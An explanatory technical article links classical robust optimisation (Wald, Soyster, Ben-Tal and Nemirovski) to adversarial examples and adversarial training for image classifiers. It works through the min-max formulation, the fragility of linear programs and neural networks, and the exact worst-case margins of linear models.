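# Robust optimisation and adversarial examples: what the classical theory guarantees for deep networks

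## Adversarial examples as a worst-case optimisation problem

Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematical optimisation for finding decisions that hold up when the data behind them are wrong by any amount within a stated limit. An engineer does this informally when sizing a beam for the heaviest load the building code allows instead of the average load. Since 2015, machine-learning researchers have used the same idea to train neural networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets them wrong. Part of the case for this method rests on theorems from robust optimisation, most of which apply to convex problems. Whether a deep network meets the theorems' conditions depends on which part of the argument uses them.

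### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes such a function through many layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its parameters, $\theta$. The network usually outputs a probability for each label, and the label with the highest probability is the classification.

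A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how bad the output on input $x$ is when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 3.0 when it is 0.05.

Training lowers the average loss over a set of labelled examples using the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. A small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss. Most attacks instead hold the parameters fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the loss.

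Whether small downhill or uphill steps reach a global optimum depends on the shape of the function. A global optimum is a point at least as good as every other point, while a local optimum is only guaranteed to be at least as good as the points near it. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if the segment never runs above it. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, and so is every local maximum of a concave function. The loss of a deep network is generally neither convex in the parameters nor concave in the input, which causes most of the difficulty in applying the classical theorems.

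### A panda, and some ostriches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image $x$, picked another label, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign that label to $x + r$. They made the AlexNet image classifier label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their search method would have found the exact smallest change if the loss had been convex, but it was not, so they found only an approximation.

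The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, using the sign of the gradient at that pixel to choose the direction. This shift corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

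Random disturbances of the same size do much less harm. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Testing a network on noisy inputs is therefore a poor way to measure the harm an adversary could do, which is a maximum over the permitted changes.

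### From Wald's minimax rule to robust optimisation

Statisticians were working on minimax problems well before neural networks existed. In 1939 Abraham Wald treated estimation and hypothesis testing as special cases of one general decision problem. According to the University of St Andrews' biography *Abraham Wald*, the same paper defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. Risk is the expected loss of a decision rule, given the true state of the world. The University of St Andrews also records some disagreement over how much Wald's rule owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) describes both "Bayes solutions", which minimise some average risk, and "minimax solutions", which minimise the maximum risk.

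Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, extended worst-case reasoning to minimising a cost under constraints. Soyster let the coefficients of a constraint vary within sets and counted a plan as feasible only if it stayed within the available resources for every coefficient value in those sets. If a van must carry three crates that nominally weigh 10 kg each, and each may be up to 1 kg heavier or lighter, Soyster's approach requires a capacity of 33 kg rather than the nominal 30 kg.

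The field now calls the set of values that the data may take the *uncertainty set*. For the van it contains every triple of weights between 9 and 11 kg. The *robust counterpart* of a problem is what results from requiring its constraints to hold for every element of that set. In the general form that Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, give, with a decision $x$, a cost $f_0$ and uncertain data $u_i$ in the $i$-th constraint, it reads

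$$\min_x\ f_0(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(x,u_i)\le 0\ \text{ for all } u_i\in\mathcal U_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

If the sets are continuous, the problem has infinitely many constraints, and it is not obvious that anyone can solve it. The modern field took off in the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others showed that many useful cases can be solved. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) proved in *Robust Convex Optimization* that, with ellipsoidal uncertainty sets, the robust versions of several important classes of convex problem are exactly or approximately tractable. Fast algorithms for convex problems arrived at about the same time. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim later relaxed Soyster's model by allowing only a chosen number of coefficients to deviate at once, so the van needs 31 kg if only one crate can be overweight.

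These results covered particular pairings of functions and sets. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that even when the original problem is convex, its robust counterpart is in general intractable.

### The min-max problem

Training a classifier involves a cost to minimise and, in the plain version, no constraints. The uncertainty therefore sits in the cost, and the textbook remedy is to move it into constraints with auxiliary variables. Let $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ be the training examples. (The letter $x$ now stands for an input; the decision is $\theta$.) Let $S$ be the perturbation set, the changes $\delta$ that the adversary may add to an input. Give each example a ceiling $t_i$ on its loss:

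$$\min_{\theta,\,t_1,\dots,t_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\le t_i\ \text{ for all }\delta\in S \text{ and all } i.$$

For fixed $\theta$, the lowest ceiling that satisfies the constraints for example $i$ is the largest loss over $S$. Putting that value in place of $t_i$ leaves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

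The *inner maximisation* holds the parameters fixed and finds the perturbation that makes the loss largest. An attack on the network tries to solve this problem. The *outer minimisation* chooses the parameters that make the resulting worst-case loss smallest. In the panda example, $S$ would be the set of all $\delta$ in which no entry exceeds 0.007 in absolute value, which is a ball in the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$.

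Ordinary training and the min-max problem can lead to different parameters. Suppose there is one input, three permitted perturbations (the first being no change), and two candidate parameter settings. The losses under the three perturbations are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0 for setting A, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for setting B. Ordinary training selects A because its loss on the unchanged input is lower (0.1 against 0.3), but B solves the min-max problem because its worst loss is lower (0.5 against 3.0).

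The formula differs from Wald's in where it takes the maximum. Wald maximised an expected loss over possible states of the world, whereas here the maximum is inside the average, because the adversary sees each input before choosing how to change it. This order favours the adversary, since an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages.

The vocabularies of the two fields line up as follows.

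| Robust optimisation | Machine learning | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Decision variable | Model parameters | $\theta$ |
| Nominal data | Unperturbed input | $x$ |
| Realisation of the uncertain data | Perturbed input | $x+\delta$ |
| Uncertainty set | Perturbation set, or attack model | $S$ |
| Nominal problem | Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) | $\min_\theta$ of the average $L$ |
| Worst-case subproblem | Inner maximisation; an attack tries to solve it | $\max_{\delta\in S} L$ |
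| Robust counterpart | The problem that adversarial training tries to solve | $\min_\theta$ of the average $\max_{\delta\in S} L$ |

### Who made the link, and what they claimed

Adversarial training replaces each input with a perturbed version found by attacking the current model. The method slightly predates its justification. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of clean and attacked digits, and its error rate under their own one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They noted that the procedure could be seen as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary, but did not develop the point.

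In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) placed an uncertainty set around every training example, wrote down the min-max problem, and presented the existing training recipes as special cases of it. They stated that finding the exact worst perturbation is intractable in general, so their algorithm takes a single step in the input to increase the loss, then a single step in the parameters to reduce it.

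The version that stuck is the one in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the problem with an expectation over the whole data distribution $\mathcal D$ in place of the average over a training set,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

traced the formulation back to Wald, and made it the definition of what a defence should achieve. (They call it a saddle point problem. Strictly, a saddle point is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by moving alone, and a min-max problem can have a solution without having one of those.) Earlier defences had mostly answered specific attacks, and nobody could say what they guaranteed. Mądry and colleagues argued that a small value of the min-max problem gives a guarantee that no permitted attack will fool the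 network.

For a single input this is true by definition, and cross-entropy gives a precise threshold. If the worst-case loss on an input is below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, the correct label keeps a probability above one half under every permitted perturbation, so the network always classifies the input correctly. In the toy case, setting B meets this condition, but setting A does not. The guarantee is weaker for an average. If the worst-case loss averages $v$, at most a share $v/\ln 2$ of the inputs can have a worst-case loss of $\ln 2$ or more, so an average of 0.07 still allows about one input in ten to be vulnerable. This reasoning requires knowing that the maximum is small, but it does not require convexity or depend on how $\theta$ was found.

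The networks of Mądry and colleagues came closer to meeting the guarantee's premise on digits than on photographs. Their MNIST network still classified 89.3% of test digits correctly under the strongest attack they ran on it directly, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 45.8%, with changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Each misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.69, so the worst-case loss on the CIFAR-10 test set averaged at least 0.37 (0.542 × 0.69), and the premise clearly did not hold there. The MNIST figure is harder to interpret because it is a robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under a given attack, and a better attack could only have lowered it.

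### What has to hold before a network inherits the guarantee

Between the formula and a trained network lie five steps, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The perturbation set has to be the right one. It should contain whatever a real adversary would do and leave out changes that alter the correct answer. A small $\ell_\infty$ ball misses the stickers on a stop sign that Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, give as an example of a visible but inconspicuous attack. A large ball has the opposite fault: once each pixel may move by more than half its range, an adversary can turn any image into uniform grey, and no classifier can be right about that.

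2. Someone has to solve the inner maximisation. An attack yields one permitted perturbation and its loss, which is a lower bound on the maximum. In the toy case, an attack that tries only the first two perturbations reports 0.2 for setting A and 0.4 for setting B, and training would settle on A, the vulnerable one. Mądry and colleagues relied on projected gradient descent (repeated gradient steps, each followed by a return to the permitted set) and conceded that their experiments could not rule out isolated maxima with much larger losses.

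3. The parameter step has to lower the worst-case loss. Adversarial training computes a gradient at the attacked input, as though the perturbation would stay put when the parameters move. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, whose exact assumptions, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, their networks do not meet.

4. The steps have to add up to a low value. A sequence of valid downhill steps on a non-convex function can stall somewhere poor, and even the best parameters may leave a large worst-case loss if the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every input, although ordinary training of the same networks could give accurate classifiers.

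5. The low value has to carry over to new inputs. Training works on the average over $n$ examples, while the guarantee that people want concerns the expectation over $\mathcal D$. A network can have a small worst-case loss around every training image and a large one around the next image that arrives.

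## Why solutions fitted to unperturbed data are fragile

Robust optimisation would matter little if ordinary optimal solutions still worked when the data changed slightly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested this on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints.

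### Ninety linear programs

In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) explain how they decided which coefficients in each program were uncertain. They treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equality constraint, or if it was a simple fraction with a denominator of at most 100. A coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem, while one like −8.598819 looks like a measurement, so they counted it as uncertain. They solved each program with CPLEX, a commercial solver, then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints.

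In 13 of the 90 programs, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in one, PILOT4 (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009).

They also print one of PILOT4's 410 constraints in full, together with CPLEX's solution, so a reader can see what goes wrong. The constraint requires a certain sum to be at least 23.387. One exact term contributes +104,958.3, seven uncertain terms contribute −104,934.9 between them, and the sum meets the requirement with nothing to spare. If every uncertain coefficient is really 0.1% larger in size, the negative terms grow by 104.9 and the sum falls short by about 450% of the right-hand side. (The 2002 survey gives 0.01% as the error behind this 450%, but the printed coefficients give only 45% for errors that small. The 210,000% must therefore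 come from a different constraint.)

The constraint fails often because it has no slack. Minimising a linear objective moves the solution in one direction until a constraint stops it, so the optimum lies on the boundary of at least one constraint. Random errors that are as likely to loosen a tight constraint as to tighten it will therefore violate it about half the time. Ben-Tal and colleagues found a violation probability of 0.50 in 1,000 random draws with errors of up to 0.1%.

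The violation in PILOT4 is large because large terms in the constraint nearly cancel. The absolute values of the uncertain terms add up to about 4,500 times the right-hand side, so a 0.1% error in each term can violate the constraint by about 450% of the right-hand side. Soyster's van also has no slack if its capacity is the nominal 30 kg, but a 0.1% error in every crate's weight overloads it by only 0.1%.

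The 2002 survey gives an even more extreme example, an antenna made of 40 rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring so that the antenna responds to signals from one range of angles and ignores the rest. With exact weights, the optimal design had an unwanted response of 0.018, against a wanted response of about 1. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas with random errors of up to 0.1% in the weights, the unwanted response was between 97 and 536. Errors that small can produce a response of 536 only if, at some angle, the absolute values of the rings' contributions total at least 536,000 and the contributions almost completely cancel when the weights are exact. A robust design had an unwanted response of about 0.066 under the same errors.

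Perturbations do less damage when the solution cannot contain large terms that cancel. Bertsimas and colleagues computed investment portfolios that were optimal for 300 months of past returns, then changed the returns at random by up to 1%. The probability of losing money rose by at most 5–6%. Their investor could neither borrow nor sell short, so the portfolio could not contain huge positions that offset each other.

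For the NETLIB programs, protecting a solution against data errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. Far less fragile solutions that were almost as good therefore existed, but nothing in the original problems would lead a solver to choose them. MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, a guide from a maker of optimisation software, warns that small adjustments cannot always repair a fragile solution and that some solutions must be completely reshaped.

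### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used similar arithmetic to explain why neural networks are fragile. MNIST digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and an adversary may change each pixel by 0.1.

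An adversary who gives each pixel's change the same sign as its weight gains 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per pixel, or 784 × 0.005 = 3.92 in total. If the signs are random and independent instead, most of the contributions cancel. Their variances add, so the total has a variance of 784 × 0.005² and a standard deviation of √784 × 0.005 = 0.14.

If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a score of 2 gives the correct class a probability of 88%. A typical random change leaves that probability between 87% and 89%, while the adversary can lower the score to −1.92 and the probability to 13%.

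With $n$ inputs, weights of size $w$ and changes of size $\varepsilon$, the aligned shift is $nw\varepsilon$ and the typical random shift is $\sqrt n\,w\varepsilon$. Their ratio is $\sqrt n$, which is 28 for MNIST and about 388 for a colour image with 150,528 values. This is why a network can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a much smaller, deliberately chosen change. Unequal weights make the ratio smaller, and the general formula for the aligned shift uses the dual norm, which the next section covers.

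A deep network is not linear, but it may be close to linear over the short distance between an image and its adversarial version. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, NeurIPS 2024) tested this on two adversarially trained classifiers, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet, by measuring how much the gradient with respect to the input changes across a perturbation of the usual size. The gradient changed very little in random directions and more in the adversarial direction, where the average relative change was nearly the same for both classifiers even though the ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values. The paper presents this as support for near-linearity. However, both networks had been trained to resist attacks, so the result may not apply to ordinary networks. Those cannot be exactly linear, because attacks with several steps beat one-step attacks on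 them.

The aligned shift grows with the number of pixels, but the difference between the classes can grow too. If typical images of the two classes differ by 0.5 in every pixel, in the directions of the weights' signs, their scores differ by 784 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 19.6, and a shift of 3.92 will not move a typical image from one class to the other. A linear classifier is fragile only if it puts a lot of weight on directions in which the classes barely differ. High dimension explains why chosen changes do so much more harm than random ones, but not why training produces such weights.

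### What gradient descent selects

Part of the answer may lie in the training method. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, a paper from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, proved that gradient-based training can end at a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. They studied two-layer networks of the form

$$N_\theta(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

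where the sign of the output gives the label, +1 or −1. Each term of the sum is a hidden unit, and the function $\max(0,z)$ is called a ReLU. The $m$ training inputs have $d$ entries each and lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has a size of about 1.

Robust networks exist under a mild condition. If the inner product of any two training inputs is at most $a\,d$ in absolute value, for some constant $a<1$, then a network with at least $m$ hidden units can label every training input correctly, even after any perturbation of Euclidean length up to $(1-a)\sqrt d/4$. No network can tolerate much larger perturbations, because two points on the sphere are never more than $2\sqrt d$ apart.

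The negative result concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It relies on earlier work showing that, with the logistic or exponential loss, once the total loss is low enough for every training example to be correct, the parameters converge in direction to a stationary point of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

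Only the direction of the parameter vector matters, since multiplying all parameters by the same positive number never changes the sign of the output. Vardi and colleagues assume that each class contains at least a share $c$ of the examples, and that the number of examples satisfies $m\le (d+1)/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different training inputs. Every stationary point is then fragile, because a single vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$ and with a length of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, flips the label of every training input when subtracted from the positive inputs or added to the negative ones. This vector is shorter than $\sqrt d$ by a factor of order $c\sqrt m$. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting point from which training succeeds.

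Their own worked example shows the mechanism. Let $d=784$ and take 784 training inputs, where input $j$ has the value 28 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Half of the inputs are positive and half are negative. Give the network one hidden unit for each input, with an output weight equal to that input's label. If $u_j$ is the value in position $j$, these two versions of the hidden units both give every training input an output of exactly +1 or −1, as required:

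| | Hidden unit $j$ | $\|\theta\|^2$ | Perturbation that flips a positive input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | $\max(0,\,u_j/14-1)$ | 1,572 | Length of at least 14 |
| Fragile network | $\max(0,\,u_j/28)$ | 785 | Length 2.83 is enough |

Adding 1/7 to each of the 392 positions that belong to negative inputs fools the fragile network. The corresponding hidden units then contribute −1/196 each, or −2 in total, which changes the output from +1 to −1. As in Goodfellow's arithmetic, hundreds of tiny effects of the same sign add up. The same change has no effect on the robust network, because the −1 inside each hidden unit keeps it switched off. But the fragile network has smaller parameters, so it is better by the criterion that gradient flow tends towards.

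The theorem covers few data sets. Even if all inputs are at right angles to each other, it allows at most 261 examples in 784 dimensions, which excludes both the example above and MNIST, with its 60,000 training images. Vardi and colleagues extended the result to larger data sets in which only the examples with an output of exactly ±1 meet the conditions, and they ran experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs and random labels. At least 92% of the examples were at or near the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped all of those. Changing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. These results all concern two-layer networks and their own training inputs, so they suggest a mechanism for deep networks but don't prove that it operates there.

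### Tight constraints and missing constraints

This result resembles the NETLIB study. In the theorem, every training example's constraint holds with equality, as PILOT4's does at the optimum. Keeping the parameters small also reduces slack, since in the example it removes the −1 that kept the hidden units off. In both cases a robust alternative was available, but the objective did not favour it.

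The linear program and the network fail differently, though. In a linear program, the tight constraint is the one that is violated when the data change. In the network, the constraint requires an output of magnitude at least 1, and the label changes only at 0, so a tight constraint does not cause a mistake on its own. The mistakes happen at inputs near the training data, where the training problem has no constraints.

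In some directions the data impose no requirement at all. Suppose a certain pixel is zero in every training image. The gradient for a first-layer weight on that pixel is proportional to the pixel's value, so it is always zero, and the weight keeps its random starting value throughout training. Melamed and colleagues use the same fact for data that lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Every gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to the first-layer weights, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes. For a two-layer network with a smooth activation function, whose slope is always at least $\beta$, they proved that the perpendicular part of the input gradient very probably has a length of about $\beta$ or more when the dimension is high. The output therefore responds to changes that no training image contains. (A penalty on the size of the weights would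 shrink this response.)

The vector $z$ of Vardi and colleagues, by contrast, lies inside the data's subspace because it is a sum of training inputs. Within that subspace, the training problem fixes the output at the training inputs, but not at a training input with small amounts of many others added.

The two kinds of fragility also differ in whether random errors reveal them. In the PILOT4 constraint, only seven uncertain terms matter, and the worst error (104.9) is only three times the standard deviation of a uniformly random error (35). An engineer could therefore have found the problem by trying a few random errors, which is in effect what the NETLIB study did. A network with thousands of inputs can easily pass the same test and still be fragile.

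### Fragile features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the fragile directions carry real information about the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y\,f(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average of $y\,f(x+\delta)$ is still positive when an adversary chooses the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that minimises this product for each input. Ordinary training favours useful features, whether or not they are robustly useful.

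A small version of the Gaussian model in their paper shows how this produces fragile weights. Suppose an input has two independent measurements, A and B. For the positive class, A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. For the negative class, both means change sign. B alone identifies the class 98% of the time, against 84% for A. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 40 for B, so a typical positive input scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering B by 0.2 reduces the score by 8 and flips the label, while lowering A by the same amount reduces it by only 0.2. B gets a large weight because its variance is small, even though its class means differ by only 0.2. This is one reason for the large weights that the linear arithmetic left unexplained.

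To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10 training images, chose a random target class for each one, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, nearly all the new labels would look wrong. Yet a new classifier trained on these images got 63.3% of the unmodified test images right, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that helps classify ordinary images.

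Some of the accuracy might come from traces of robust features in the perturbations. Gabriel Goh, in a response to the paper, found that such traces can account for a small amount of it. A second version of the experiment largely rules out this explanation. The original class determined the target class, so that all dog images, for example, might be assigned the target class "cat". The robust features then indicate the wrong class and should lower the test accuracy, but the new classifier still reached 43.7%.

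The same account explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. They transfer even between networks trained on separate samples, and predictive features would be present in both samples. Leftover random weights cannot easily explain transfer, because they differ from one network to the next. The vector $z$ depends only on the training set, so it would fool every two-layer network that gradient flow can reach from that set, but this does not account for transfer between networks trained on separate samples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also those that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often, which is consistent with the explanation based on predictive features.

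They also found that fragility depends on the data as well as the training method. They built a training set whose images kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with considerable robustness on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the classifier had almost no robustness.

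Predictive features cannot be the whole explanation, however. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random labels, so no feature could have predicted the label of a new input, yet the networks were still fragile. Some researchers also blame a shortage of training examples, which affects how robustness carries over to new inputs. The cause of fragility affects what robust training can achieve. If a robust network fits the data equally well, as in the two-layer example, robustness need not reduce accuracy. In the Gaussian example, however, giving up B lowers a classifier's accuracy from 99% to 84%.

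## Linear models, where the worst case can be computed exactly

In the MNIST example, 3.92 was the most that any permitted perturbation could shift the classifier's score. A formula gives this maximum shift for every linear classifier, so there is no need to search for the worst perturbation, and the min-max problem becomes an ordinary convex one. For deep networks, the formula is only approximate.

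### The worst margin

A linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ predicts the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. If the correct label $y$ is +1 or −1, the *margin* $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation $\delta$ changes it to

$$y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)+y\,w\cdot\delta,$$

and only the last term depends on $\delta$. The *dual norm* of $w$ is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size one can cause, $\|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le1}w\cdot u$. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can cause $\varepsilon$ times as much, in either direction, because a norm ball is symmetric. Therefore

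$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

The dual norm depends on how the limit measures perturbations. If each coordinate may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the term $w_j\delta_j$ is at most $\varepsilon|w_j|$, and the adversary can reach that value in every coordinate at once. The dual of the maximum norm is therefore the sum of absolute values, $\|w\|_1$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the adversary does best by changing only the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value, so the dual norm is $\max_j|w_j|$.

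Take $w=(2,-1)$, $b=0$ and the input $x=(1,\,0.5)$ with label +1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If each coordinate may change by 0.3, the adversary lowers the first and raises the second, which gives (0.7, 0.8) and a margin of 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. The formula agrees, since 1.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.6. The *hinge loss*, $\max(0,\,1-\text{margin})$, rises from 0 to 0.4. The prediction is still correct, and the adversary would need 1.5/3 = 0.5 per coordinate to reach the decision boundary. Other ways of measuring the same 0.3 do less damage:

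| Limit of 0.3 on | Dual norm of $w$ | Worst perturbation | Worst margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate | 3 | (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Euclidean length | 2.24 | (−0.27, 0.13) | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 2 | (−0.3, 0) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The same perturbation is worst for every loss that falls as the margin grows, including cross-entropy. It also settles whether an input is safe. The classifier gets the input right under every permitted perturbation exactly when the margin exceeds $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the best attack and the best proof give the same accuracy. (If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the adversary may have less room than $\varepsilon$ in some coordinates, and the formula then overstates the harm.)

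With more than two classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class. The lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival class $k$ is a linear function of the input with weights $w_y-w_k$, so the worst lead over that rival is the original lead minus $\varepsilon\|w_y-w_k\|_*$. The input is safe exactly when the smallest of these worst leads is positive.

### A convex training problem

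Averaging the worst-case hinge loss over $n$ training examples gives the robust counterpart of the linear classifier:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The margin is linear in $w$ and $b$, every norm is convex, and taking the larger of a convex function and zero keeps it convex. The whole objective is therefore convex, and any local minimum that a solver finds is global. For the maximum norm, the problem is even a linear program, with an extra variable $u_j$ for the absolute value of each weight:

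$$\min\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+\varepsilon\sum_ju_j,\quad \xi_i\ge0,\quad -u_j\le w_j\le u_j.$$

With 784 pixels and 10,000 examples this has 11,569 variables, which is a modest size for a linear program.

The worst-case hinge loss is convex in $w$ and $b$ for any perturbation set, because the loss is convex in them for each fixed perturbation and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The shape of the set does matter for the inner problem, which is to maximise the loss over $\delta$. The hinge loss is also convex in $\delta$, and maximising a convex function can be difficult because it can have many local maxima on the edge of the set. A linear classifier doesn't have this difficulty because its loss depends on $\delta$ only through the single number $w\cdot\delta$.

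So for linear classifiers, a solver can find the lowest worst-case training loss that any choice of weights can reach.

### Robustness as a penalty on the weights

Statisticians had long used terms like $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ for *regularisation*, which usually means adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss so that the model does not fit noise in its training data. In several linear problems, this penalty exactly equals the extra loss that an adversary can cause.

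El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, studied least squares, which fits a linear function to numerical targets. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the inputs and let $y$ now be the vector of targets. Least squares minimises the length of the residual $Xw-y$. Suppose that $X$ and $y$ contain errors whose squares add up to at most $\rho^2$. These errors add the vector $\Delta X\,w-\Delta y$ to the residual, with a length of at most $\rho\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2+1}$. An adversary reaches that limit by pointing the added vector along the existing residual, so the worst-case length is

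$$\|Xw-y\|_2+\rho\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2+1}.$$

The second term penalises large weights, much as ridge regression does by adding the squared length of $w$ to the squared residual. El Ghaoui and Lebret solved the problem with convex cone programming, using about as much computation as one singular value decomposition of the data matrix. Their method also provides a rigorous way to compute the strength of the penalty, which statisticians otherwise tend to tune by trial and error.

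The penalty depends on the uncertainty set. If only $X$ is uncertain and the errors in each column (all the measurements of one feature) have Euclidean length at most $\rho$, the penalty is $\rho\|w\|_1$. The Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero, uses this penalty.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a similar equivalence for classification. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss plus a penalty on the norm of $w$. In their robust problem, the adversary has a total budget $c$ to divide among all the training inputs, and

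$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big)=c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big).$$

The proof starts from the fact that a disturbance of size $s$ to one input lowers its margin by at most $s\|w\|_*$. This raises its hinge loss by no more than that amount, so the total loss cannot rise by more than $c\|w\|_*$. The adversary can reach this limit by using the whole budget on one example with a margin of 1 or less, where every further reduction in the margin adds to the loss in full. Xu and colleagues guarantee that such an example exists by assuming that the training data are not linearly separable, so that every choice of $w$ and $b$ misclassifies at least one example. Their general theorem also covers other shared budgets, provided that the set of disturbances for a single input is bounded and symmetric.

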